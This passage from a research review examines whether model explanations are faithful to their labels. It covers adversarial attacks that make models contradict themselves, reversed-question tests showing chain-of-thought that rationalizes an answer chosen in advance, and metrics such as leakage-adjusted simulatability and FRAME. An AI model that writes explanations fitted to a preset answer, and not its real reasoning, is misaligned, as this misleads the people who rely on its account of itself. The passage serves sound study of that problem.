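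The attack targeted NILE (Kumar and Talukdar's system, which has one generator per label), CAGE, and WT5-base (a version of T5 trained to explain its answers). On CoS-E, the attack keeps the question and correct answer fixed and rewrites the other two choices. The success rate is the share of test items for which the attack finds at least one contradiction. The e-SNLI figures are scaled down to account for unnatural hypotheses.

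| Dataset | Model | Success rate | Success rate after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | NILE | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CoS-E | CAGE | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 0.95% | 0.84% |

These rates depend on the attack as much as on the model. Jang and colleagues also ran the 2019 attack on WT5-base, and it succeeded on 2.19% of the e-SNLI items after ten days of computing. The new attack reached 12.88% in 40 minutes. A model may have a low rate only because no one has tried a more effective attack on it, so the rise from 4.51% to 12.88% is not evidence that newer models contradict themselves more.

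The table doesn't compare generation orders either. Sun classes NILE as explain-then-predict, though its order is hard to determine, and the three systems differ in many other ways. Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations don't necessarily mean fewer contradictions. On CoS-E, people rated WT5-base's explanations above CAGE's (0.55 against 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1), but WT5-base contradicted itself more. On e-SNLI, the better-rated model, NILE, contradicted itself less. Two comparisons with opposite results support Jang and colleagues' conclusion, but not much more than that.

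The repair adds background knowledge to the input. For each entity in the premise or question, it finds the ConceptNet facts that mention the entity and adds the one with the highest weight as a sentence. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man riding a dirt bike through the air. Without the repair, WT5-base labelled "A man is on a motorbike" an entailment because "A dirt bike is a motorbike", but labelled "The man is riding a motorbike" a contradiction because "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". When the input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model labelled both hypotheses entailment and gave the same correct explanation for each.

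Jang and colleagues report that the repair defended 58% of the examples that the attack had broken, and that on average 20% of the remaining contradictions were new. Together, these figures imply that total contradictions should fall by nearly half. They fell that much only for CAGE, and by little more than a tenth for WT5-base on either dataset, so the 58% may be a share of something other than test items. Accuracy and explanation quality hardly changed.

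One failure suggests why adding facts has a limited effect. Given a premise about a family enjoying the feel of ocean waves lapping at their feet, the repaired WT5-base labelled "A family is at the beach" an entailment, explaining that the waves imply they are at the beach. It gave the same label to "The family is not at the beach", explaining that the waves imply they are not. The repair had retrieved the fact that feet have fingerprints. The model wrote an explanation to suit each hypothesis, so the cause may have been a bias towards accepting hypotheses rather than a lack of knowledge.

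### Asking a language model again, or the other way round

Reversing the question is an easy way to test a language model for this kind of bias toward agreeing. If X and Y differ in size, exactly one of "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" has the answer yes. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 4,834 such pairs on topics such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the locations of cities. They asked 15 models and model settings from 2024 and 2025 each question ten times, instructing them to think step by step before answering yes or no, so all the explanations came before the answers.

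A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer. The model also had to favor yes or no across that whole type of question, and it had to do worse on the question where the favored answer was wrong. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small budget for extended thinking, had the lowest rate, 0.04%, or two pairs. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

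One flagged pair of questions compares the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash said in 198 of 200 responses that the river is not south of the salt flat, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 responses, in many of them because the two places are on different continents and "south of" would not mean much. The other 74 responses didn't end in no, so the model also answered inconsistently when the same question was repeated.

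Camburu and colleagues' two possible faults apply here too. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, in which case the explanation could accurately reflect bad information. Or the model might lean towards an answer from the start and write reasons to fit. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the second account, with some evidence that the 2019 study lacked. Across the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs each, the model changed only its facts in a median of 52% of those pairs, for example by giving different release dates for the same film. In a median of 18%, it kept the facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did, and differences in recall can't explain those pairs.

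Arcuschin and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple predictors that use a network's internal activations, on Llama 3.3 70B. The best probe used activations from the prompt, before any reasoning, to estimate how often the model would say yes to a given type of question. It accounted for about two thirds of the variance on types it hadn't been trained on. This figure is probably somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many layers and positions, and they call their evidence on the cause preliminary. If they are right, the answer is partly settled before the explanation begins, much as Kumar and Talukdar suspected of natural language inference models.

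A simpler test is to repeat a question without rewording it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models graduate economics exam problems in five waves and measured how stable their final answers were. The index is 1 if the answer never changes, and each change lowers it by 0.2. It was 0.860 when the prompt asked for no explanation and 0.878 when it did, or about 0.7 and 0.6 changes per problem over the five waves. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy from 55.2% to 62.2% but made the answers only slightly more stable. The index tracks only answers, so contradictory explanations that reach the same answer would count as perfectly stable. The study also compared only asking for an explanation with not asking, so it doesn't show whether the explanation's position matters.

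Sometimes a single response contradicts itself. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a charity dinner where a Jewish guest is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. Asked who is giving, a model reasoned that the Jewish guest was giving because they were donating items, then answered that it was the Sikh guest. Their system turns such explanations into yes-or-no questions, here "Is donating items giving?", and checks whether the model's reply is consistent with what it said before. Good questions are hard to generate automatically, and at least two human evaluators gave full marks to only 45% of the best version's questions. Villa and colleagues also warn, in agreement with the 2019 argument, that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, because a model could give the same false account of itself every time.

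### Contradiction rates in the two orders

Testing whether order affects contradictions requires a contradiction rate for each order on the same questions, which the results so far don't provide. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) gave four models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once asking for the answer first and once for the reasoning first, but compared the two orders with each other. The two answers agreed between 65.8% (Gemini 1.5 Flash on logic puzzles) and 90.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a wordplay task) of the time.

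One of Xie's examples, which resembles the river and the salt flat, asks whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When Claude answered first, it said no and explained that Wole Soyinka won the 1986 literature prize as an individual, not for his country. When it reasoned first, it cited the same prize and concluded that Nigeria had won. The two explanations differ only on whether an individual's prize counts for the country. Xie takes disagreements like this as evidence that the order matters. However, the answers in *Wrong and More Confident* changed between waves with no change in the prompt, so some of Xie's disagreements would probably have occurred even if the order had stayed the same. Running each order twice would have shown how many.

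The closest thing to a real comparison is *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026), which showed models photos from the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two false but plausible ones. For a photo of a dagger, the true statement calls it a traditional khanjar, and the false ones call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. The model judges each statement separately, and the study counts how often it accepts a false statement about a photo when it has also accepted the true one. This amounts to a contradiction rate for a fixed scene, with the photo as the premise. It covers only true-or-false verdicts, though, not the content of the explanations.

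The table gives these rates for prompts that ask for the answer first and then for prompts that ask for the reasoning first:

| Model | English | Standard Arabic | Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8% → 12% | 11% → 15% | 14% → 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% → 16% | 27% → 23% | 31% → 24% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12% → 13% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 39% |
| AIN | 11% → 25% | 35% → 66% | 43% → 63% |

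Reasoning first did worse in nine of the twelve cases. Gemma did better with it in all three languages, so the effect is less consistent than Mousi and colleagues' summary suggests. The two models built for Arabic had the largest gaps. Part of Fanar-Oryx's gap reflects how readily it answers "true", since a model that rejects most statements will seldom accept two that conflict. On the dialects, it accepted 59% of the true statements when it answered first and 76% when it reasoned first.

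Mousi and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer first anchors the model to the image, while reasoning first gives it room to add conditions that the question doesn't require. Their results show that the wording of the prompt also matters. Under a third prompt that asked only for true or false, AIN accepted a false statement 79% of the time on the dialects, compared with 43% when the prompt asked for an answer and then a reason. The model answers first in both cases, so the drop must come from the wording and not the explanation. The wording may also account for some of the gap between answering first and reasoning first.

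## Measuring the association between labels and explanations

A model could avoid contradicting itself and still write explanations that have little to do with its labels. Two papers from 2020 tried to measure the connection directly. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a model's labels and explanations depend on the input in the same way, and Hase and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's label.

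### What a reader can recover from the explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a pipeline with a joint model, both built from T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. In the pipeline, one T5 model, trained without labels, writes the explanation. A second T5 model predicts the label from that explanation alone, except on CoS-E, where it also receives the answer choices. The joint model writes the label before the explanation, as WT5 does.

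To compare the explanations, they gave those from each system to the pipeline's second T5, which they had trained to predict the correct label from human explanations. The last row below shows how often the joint model's own labels were correct.

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, human explanations | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Reader, joint model's explanations | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
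| Reader, pipeline's explanations | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Joint model's own labels | 90.81% | 64.84% | 55.61% |

The reader does better with the joint model's explanations on all three datasets, by 1.4 points on e-SNLI and about 8 on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend on the label as well as the input. Some datasets, for example, annotate the same sentences for several tasks, such as word meanings and grammatical structure. An explainer that receives only the sentence would have to write the same explanation for every task. They suggest the gap is small on e-SNLI because its half a million training examples share three labels, so even an explainer that never sees the labels can learn which kinds of explanation go with which pairs. CoS-E has fewer than 10,000 training questions, and the answer choices differ from question to question.

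In the last row, a reader given only the joint model's explanation (and the choices, on CoS-E) finds the correct label almost as often as the joint model does. This suggests a simpler reading, that the explanation mostly restates or supports a label the model has already chosen. It also means that the reader test partly measures the system's labeling accuracy, so a system that chose many wrong labels and explained each one clearly would get a low score.

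The result doesn't establish that putting the label first produces better explanations, because the joint model learned from labels during training and also has a label available when it writes each explanation. The pipeline's explainer has neither advantage. Separating these two effects requires training a single model in both orders, as a later T5 study did with the same reader test.

The reader in an explanation-only pipeline never sees the premise and hypothesis, or the CoS-E question, so the pipeline assumes that the explanation is sufficient to predict the label. This is reasonable for older tasks in which the rationale is an excerpt from a document, since people can often label the excerpt without the rest. With human explanations, Wiegreffe and colleagues gained only 1.05 points on e-SNLI by supplying the input as well, but 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11. The assumption therefore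 nearly holds on e-SNLI, where the instructions asked annotators for self-contained explanations, but fails on CoS-E. Because people wrote these explanations, poor machine-written text can't account for the gains.

Supplying the input doesn't make the generated explanations useful, though. Wiegreffe and colleagues define a rationale's quality as the accuracy of a T5 that receives the input and explanation, minus the accuracy of a T5 that receives only the input. On CoS-E v1.0, human explanations score +21.26 points, while the joint model's score −6.21 and the pipeline's −12.11, which means the generated explanations lower accuracy. Their scores are also negative on e-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11. This is probably because the T5 learned from human explanations, which nearly always support the right answer, and then followed generated ones that support a wrong answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge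 that bad labels, as well as bad explanations, can lower the score.

### Robustness equivalence

The next two experiments concern only the joint model. The first, robustness equivalence, adds noise to the input to test whether labels and explanations degrade together. T5 turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Wiegreffe and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every embedding. They raised the variance in steps and recorded how many labels changed, label accuracy and the explanations' quality scores. If the labels failed while the explanations stayed the same, or the reverse, separate mechanisms would probably be producing them.

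Both outputs broke down at similar levels of noise. On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Most labels changed between 10 and 20 on v1.11 and between 15 and 30 on e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that labels and explanations are strongly associated on all three datasets.

For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answers "have fun" and gives a valid explanation at every noise variance up to 15. At 20 it no longer names an answer, and the explanation becomes "a hamburger is a hamburger". By then the model can no longer write sensible output of any kind. Under heavy noise it often leaves out the marker that separates the label from the explanation, and Wiegreffe and colleagues then count the label as wrong, so accuracy falls to zero rather than to chance. Two unconnected networks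 with about the same tolerance for noise would also pass this test.

Two of their other examples show how different the outputs that pass the test can be. In one, a person uses a computer to talk to their granddaughter, and the question is what the computer might cause for them. The model answers "stress", where the correct answer is "happiness", and explains that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". The answer and the gist of the explanation stay the same up to a variance of 15 and both break down at 20, so the example passes, although the explanation gives no reason for stress. In the other, the question is where a man who wants air conditioning while he watches the game would have it installed. At a variance of 20 the model switches from "house" to "movie theatre", and the explanation changes to match. This is better evidence, because the output is still readable.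 But this model writes the explanation after the label, so the explanation may simply be following the new label.

### Feature importance agreement

The other test, feature importance agreement, compares the input words that matter for the label with those that matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured importance with gradients, which show how much a tiny change in an input token's embedding would change the scores of the output tokens. If $\ell^{(k)}$ is the score of the $k$-th output token, and $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are the positions of the label and the explanation in the output, input token $x_i$ receives two importance values:

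$$a_{\mathcal{L}}(x_i)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal{L}}\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\ell^{(k)}\big\rVert_1,\qquad a_{\mathcal{R}}(x_i)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal{R}}\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\ell^{(k)}\big\rVert_1.$$

They then hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens by one of these rankings in all the training and test examples, trained a new model on what was left, and compared it with a model trained with the same share of tokens hidden at random. They retrained because a model trained without gaps in its input might fail because of the gaps rather than the loss of important tokens. To check the gradients, they confirmed that hiding the tokens important to the label damages labels more than random hiding does, and that hiding the tokens important to the explanation damages explanations more than random hiding does.

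The test hides the tokens that mattered for one output and measures the effect on the other. Hiding the tokens that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than hiding random tokens did, though less than hiding the tokens that mattered for the label. Hiding the tokens that mattered for the label lowered explanation quality more than hiding random tokens did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets.

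Random hiding is an easy baseline to beat because many of the tokens it hides are words like "the" that matter to neither output. Any system that answers or explains the hamburger question will need "hamburger" and "friends", even if its explanation has nothing to do with how it chose its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues also counted it as agreement if only one of the two effects was clearly larger than random. On the hamburger question, the tokens most important to the label are in the answer choice "have fun", while importance to the explanation is spread more evenly, with peaks on words such as "trying".

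Later work drops the retraining and compares the two sets of importance values directly. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) treats similar input contributions to the answer and the explanation as a necessary condition for faithfulness, and calculates them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, made this comparison on a much larger scale, with over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both models explained after answering. A rank correlation of 1 means that the input words have the same order of importance for the answer and the explanation, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

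On ECQA, the 8B model's average correlation was 0.18 with LIME, a method that hides parts of the input and records what changes, and 0.42 with a gradient-based method. With LIME, the worst of five explanations of the same answer averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. Correct and incorrect answers had nearly the same correlations. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer their better-aligned explanations. The improvement carried over to other datasets, but not from one attribution method to the other. Whether an answer and its explanation "use the same words" therefore depends heavily on the method for ranking words. There was a hint of this in the T5 experiments, where two gradient methods that were equally good at finding important tokens shared only 17% of the tokens they ranked in the top tenth.

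### Association in a model that labels first

Wiegreffe and colleagues present both tests as sanity checks and consider association necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They quote a warning from WT5's developers that such a model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation instead of giving its actual reasons.

Because the joint model writes the label first, a high association between its labels and explanations cannot mean that the written explanation drove the label. The association could arise because both outputs draw on the same encoded input, or because the label influences the explanation. The joint model passed both tests even though its label does not rely on the written explanation, so neither test can detect such reliance.

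Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't run the two tests on their pipeline, whose labels depend on the explanation by construction. Their results therefore show that labels and explanations are associated in these two senses in one label-first model, but not whether the association would be stronger or weaker in an explain-first model.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

An explanation passes the reader test if it reveals the label. Hase and colleagues treat this label leakage as a confounder. When asked where John found his old water hose, one system they tested explained its choice with "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". An observer who reads that can name the answer without learning why the system preferred the garage to the garden shed.

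Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's label, whether or not the label is correct. The observer is a T5 trained on the labels of the model under study. During training they randomly hide either the input or the explanation, so that it learns to predict from each alone and from both together. Write $\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid\cdot]$ for 1 if the observer predicts the model's label on item $i$ correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 if it doesn't. The gain from the explanation $\hat e_i$ is

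$$g_i=\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i],$$

which can be 1, 0 or −1. An item counts as leaking if the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone, so that $k_i=\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid\hat e_i]=1$. LAS averages the gain within each group and then takes the plain average of the two:

$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}g_i+\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}g_i\right),$$

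where $n_0$ is the number of non-leaking items and $n_1$ the number of leaking ones.

Suppose 80 of 100 items leak. The observer predicts the model's label correctly on 56 of the leaking items from the input alone and on 76 with the explanation, a gain of 20/80 = 0.25. On the other 20 items, the explanations reduce its correct predictions from 12 to 11, a loss of 1/20 = 0.05. Over all 100 items, its correct predictions rise from 68 to 87, a raw gain of 0.19. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 0.10.

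Hase and colleagues define "leaking" broadly, and estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. These figures almost match the reader's 84.84% and 97.67% on human explanations because both record how often a T5 gets the label from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues don't regard a leaking explanation as a bad one, since most good arguments point to their conclusion. They adjust the score to keep the leaking majority from determining it.

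It also makes the score unstable when nearly all items leak. If 97 of 100 items leak, changing the gain of one non-leaking item from 0 to 1 raises the raw gain by 0.01 and the adjusted score by about 0.17.

Hase and colleagues applied LAS to T5 versions of their four designs. They call a design "reasoning" if its explanation depends only on the input and "rationalizing" if it also depends on a label. The scores below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

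| Source of the explanation | How it relates to the label | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Written for a known label | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Reasoning | Goes into the label model, as in CAGE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Reasoning | Separate output that the label never uses | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Rationalizing | One per candidate label, then the model chooses | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
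| Rationalizing | Follows the model's own label | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that rationalizing models do better than reasoning ones, and that the rationalizing version with one explanation per candidate scores about as well as people do. The reasoning model with separate outputs scores worst because its non-leaking explanations mislead the observer, which makes sense because it writes them without knowing its own label.

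The best rationalizing model, like NILE, writes its explanations before it chooses a label, so these results are not a clear win for predict-then-explain. The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two orders is between the second and last rows of the table, where labelling first scores higher on e-SNLI but explaining first scores higher on CoS-E. Even the ranking on CoS-E depends on the random seed. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other seeds, the label-first model got 0.32 and 6.33 on CoS-E, and the explain-first model got 1.82 and 2.46.

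The score also depends on the choice of observer. With RoBERTa in place of T5, the score for human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Three of the authors also acted as the observer on 600 items. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but the gains on individual items correlated much less (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label, so asking people which explanations they like does not solve the problem.

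LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because $n_0$ is then zero. This happened when Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried "explanations" that only stated the answer to yes-or-no questions. The quality score of Wiegreffe and colleagues, which makes no adjustment for leakage, ranked these statements above the human explanations, at 0.406 against 0.138. Jiang and colleagues use a small model to find the words that give the label away, generate versions of the explanation with those words altered to suit each label, and train the observer to make predictions that don't depend on them. Their score is 0.115 for human explanations and 0.038 for the bare answer. Explanations can evidently help without leaking, since *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* reports better predictions on QuaRTz, a dataset whose background statements contain no leakage by design.

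More recent studies of language models often have the observer predict the model's answers to related inputs instead. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the observer predicts a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. An explanation that restates one answer doesn't help much in predicting another, so leakage should matter less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, raised the average accuracy of five predictor models from 65.73% to 69.51%. *Self-CTRL* (2026) turns this kind of prediction into a training objective. One example of an explanation it rewards is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'." The policy is poor, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can tell from it where the model will refuse too much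 or too little.

### Testing the metrics

Checking a metric of this kind is awkward, because nobody knows how good an arbitrary explanation really is. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, got around this by using the model's predicted label as the explanation. Nothing can be more consistent with a label than the label itself, so they could say in advance how a metric of consistency ought to behave:

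1. It should score the bare label higher than any other explanation.
2. Its score should stay about the same if someone paraphrases the label, for example as "The hypothesis conflicts with the premise", and change a lot if someone substitutes a different label.
3. Its score for the bare label should not depend on how accurate the model is.

They tested the quality score of Wiegreffe and colleagues and a close variant of the score of Hase and colleagues. The variant trains the observer on the model's own labels but leaves out the leakage adjustment. They also tested their own metric, whose observers start from random weights, whereas the observers for the other two start from a pretrained T5.

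| | Quality score | Observer trained on the model's labels | Same, without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the bare label, e-SNLI | −1.70 | 9.10 | 54.77 |
| Change when another label replaces it, e-SNLI | 40.53 | 5.23 | 40.83 |
| Change when another label replaces it, CoS-E v1.0 | 83.09 | 15.09 | 26.21 |
| Gap between correctly and wrongly labelled items, e-SNLI | 20.18 | 32.97 | 1.85 |

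None of the existing metrics met all three requirements. On e-SNLI, telling the observer only the model's label received a slightly negative quality score on average, and the score varied widely between training runs. Both pretrained metrics also scored the bare label quite differently depending on whether the model had labelled the item correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues had warned about this confusion of explanation with accuracy. Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, because it is hard to tell what an explanation added when the observer already knows a lot about the task.

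Removing the pretraining helped considerably with the first and third requirements. Chan and colleagues call their metric competitive on the second, which is generous for CoS-E, where the quality score reacted about three times as strongly to a wrong label. They also tested the first requirement on people. To imitate an observer with no pretraining, they shifted every letter of 50 CoS-E questions by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and had five annotators learn to predict the model's answers from the scrambled text. The bare label scored 71.6 with scrambled text and 51.6 with ordinary text.

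The first requirement is hard to reconcile with the work on leakage. Chan and colleagues want the bare label to get the highest possible score, while Jiang and colleagues want it to score near zero. Both positions are sensible, because Chan and colleagues measure whether an explanation agrees with a label and Jiang and colleagues measure whether it adds anything to the label. But a metric can therefore pass the FRAME tests by rewarding an explanation that only states the label.

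Chan and colleagues accept this as a limit of the whole approach, since the explanation that maximizes consistency contains almost no information about how the model reasoned. They add that the observer has to be a different model from the one under study, because a model would predict its own label perfectly without any explanation. Taking the score as evidence of faithfulness therefore means assuming that the two models reason in much the same way, and it isn't clear what training would justify that. Chan and colleagues recommend that research on evaluating explanations move beyond this kind of consistency.

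## Fine-tuning one model in both orders

Most comparisons so far have changed the order together with something else, such as the label model's input or the size of the network. Jang and Lukasiewicz removed several of these differences. They built every system from the same pretrained network, T5-base, trained them all with the same settings, and gave the label model the full input in both orders. They compared four systems:

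- Joint model: one T5 outputs the label and then the explanation in a single sequence.
- Predict-then-explain: one T5 gives the label, and a second T5 explains it from the input and the label.
- Explain-then-predict: one T5 explains the input, and a second T5 gives the label from the input and the explanation. The second T5 trains on human explanations.
- Explain-then-predict with generated explanations: the same design, except that the explainer first writes an explanation for every training example, and the label model trains on those.

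They also varied how many training examples came with explanations, while every example kept its label. The joint model and the ordinary explain-then-predict system trained only on examples with explanations, but the other two used every label. The table gives label accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, on the e-SNLI test set and the CoS-E validation sets.

| | e-SNLI, all explanations | e-SNLI, 10% of explanations | CoS-E v1.0, all | CoS-E v1.11, all |
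|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, label first | 90.91 | 87.65 | 64.11 | 53.43 |
| Predict-then-explain | 90.81 | 90.81 | 65.05 | 57.74 |
| Explain-then-predict, human explanations | 89.22 | 83.87 | 55.96 | 46.93 |
| Explain-then-predict, generated explanations | 90.34 | 90.16 | 65.13 | 55.94 |

Predict-then-explain reaches 90.81% accuracy on e-SNLI whether it trains on all of the explanations or only a tenth of them, because its label model never receives an explanation and always trains on every label. The label model is an ordinary T5 classifier, so its accuracy doesn't measure what rationales contribute, but it is a good baseline for the other systems. Compared with this baseline, putting an explanation before the label gained 0.08 points on CoS-E v1.0 and lost accuracy everywhere else.

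Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that predict-then-explain uses data more efficiently. That is sound advice for anyone with many labels and few explanations, but the joint model's drop from 90.91% to 87.65% at 10% has little to do with order and happened because the model had a tenth of the labels. Like predict-then-explain, the joint model outputs the label first, so it could have trained on the unexplained examples by stopping after the label.

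### Exposure bias

A text generator usually trains by continuing correct text, but in use it has to continue its own text, which may contain errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Jang and Lukasiewicz extend the idea to the label model in explain-then-predict, which trains on human explanations but has to predict labels from generated ones.

When all the human explanations are available, the two explain-then-predict systems differ only in whether the label model trained on human or generated explanations. Switching to generated explanations raised accuracy by 1.1 points on e-SNLI and by about 9 points on each version of CoS-E. With only 10% of the human explanations, the gain on e-SNLI was 6 points, but this is harder to interpret because the switch also gave the label model ten times as many examples. Generating explanations for the e-SNLI training set added more than four hours.

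On CoS-E v1.11, the label model trained on human explanations scored 11 points below the plain classifier, although both had the same questions and number of labels. If it had ignored the explanations, it should have scored about the same, so it must have relied on them to some extent. The T5 behind the negative quality scores of Wiegreffe and colleagues probably failed in the same way.

Training on generated explanations closed most of the accuracy gap. One likely reason is that the label model was trained on many explanations that supported a wrong answer and learned to give explanations less weight. If so, this training both improved accuracy and reduced the model's reliance on explanations, without changing the order. Jang and Lukasiewicz didn't test this by altering explanations.

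They also adapt the reader test of Wiegreffe and colleagues, measuring how often a separate T5 predicts the correct label from the explanation alone.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI test | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 97.90% | 86.63% | 69.12% |
| Joint model | 89.74% | 60.91% | 52.01% |
| Predict-then-explain | 89.94% | 61.54% | 57.99% |
| Explain-then-predict | 88.27% | 51.61% | 36.15% |

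The label-first explanations reveal the correct label more often, as expected when the explainer is given a label. On CoS-E v1.11, the predict-then-explain figure of 57.99% is almost identical to that system's label accuracy, so the explanation mostly passes on the label it was given. The explain-then-predict explanations reveal the correct label only 36.15% of the time, yet the label model trained on generated explanations reached 55.94% using the same texts. The difference of nearly 20 points must come mainly from the question, which the reader didn't have.

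### Explaining a label the model didn't choose

A predict-then-explain system can also explain labels that its label model rejected. In one of Jang and Lukasiewicz's examples, the premise is that a person in a purple shirt is painting an image of a woman on a wall, and the hypothesis is that a woman paints a portrait of a person. The correct label is neutral, but the label model chose entailment. The explainer wrote "A portrait is an image" when given "entailment" and "Not all images are a portrait" when given "neutral".

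Jang and Lukasiewicz infer from such cases that the label model makes more mistakes than the explainer. The cases also show that a sensible explanation reveals little about the label that came before it, since the explainer wrote one for either label. But its explanations don't always fit the label. Given a man who is asleep sitting on the floor, the hypothesis that he is lying down, and the correct label, contradiction, it wrote "Sitting on the floor is a way of lying down", which supports entailment.

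Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, uses this ability to choose the label. In the simplest version, where a scorer $s$ rates one generated explanation $e_\ell$ for each candidate label $\ell$, the two steps are:

$$e_\ell \sim p(e\mid x,\ell)\ \text{ for each } \ell, \qquad \hat y=\arg\max_{\ell}\; s(x,e_\ell).$$

The first step uses the predict-then-explain order and the second uses explain-then-predict, so the explanation comes after the candidate label and before the final one.

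Kumar and Talukdar built a label-first system for comparison with NILE. Both systems use the same three explanation generators, so they show identical explanations whenever they agree on the label, even though the explanation helps decide the label only in NILE. The two also perform similarly. NILE's label accuracy is 90.73%, less than a point below the label-first system's, and annotators judged 82.4 of its first 100 explanations correct, one more than for the label-first system.

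To test whether NILE's scorer uses the explanations, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each one with an explanation for the same label from another randomly chosen pair. They did this for the full system, which had extra training to rate a pair's own explanation above unrelated ones, and for a version without that training.

| Training of the scorer | Accuracy, own explanations | Accuracy, swapped explanations |
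|---|---|---|
| Without unrelated explanations | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| With unrelated explanations | 91.3% | 35.3% |

The swap barely changed the accuracy of the version without the extra training, so that version presumably had the bias that Kumar and Talukdar feared and used only the form of each explanation. The full system's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among three labels. The two versions have the same order and design, but the full system relies far more on what the explanations say, and its accuracy without the swap is 0.3 points lower.

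The test resembles the extra training, as Kumar and Talukdar admit, so it doesn't show how the scorer would react to a relevant but wrong argument. A more common test of faithfulness, whether the explanations are sufficient on their own, would have wrongly favored the version that ignores their content. Given the explanations without the premise or hypothesis, that version scored 69.4% and the full system 46.1%.

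NILE needs a generator for each label, so it suits a task with three fixed labels. Jang and Lukasiewicz note that it could not work on CoS-E, where the answer choices change with every question.

### Predicting dementia from health records

Similar problems arise in distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The larger model usually sees the correct answer before it writes a rationale. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects a medical prediction task. The models received a person's sex and dated medical history from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and predicted whether the person would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data covered 8,802 people who developed one of these conditions in that time and 33,764 matched controls. The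 average record contained about 18 of 1,167 possible events.

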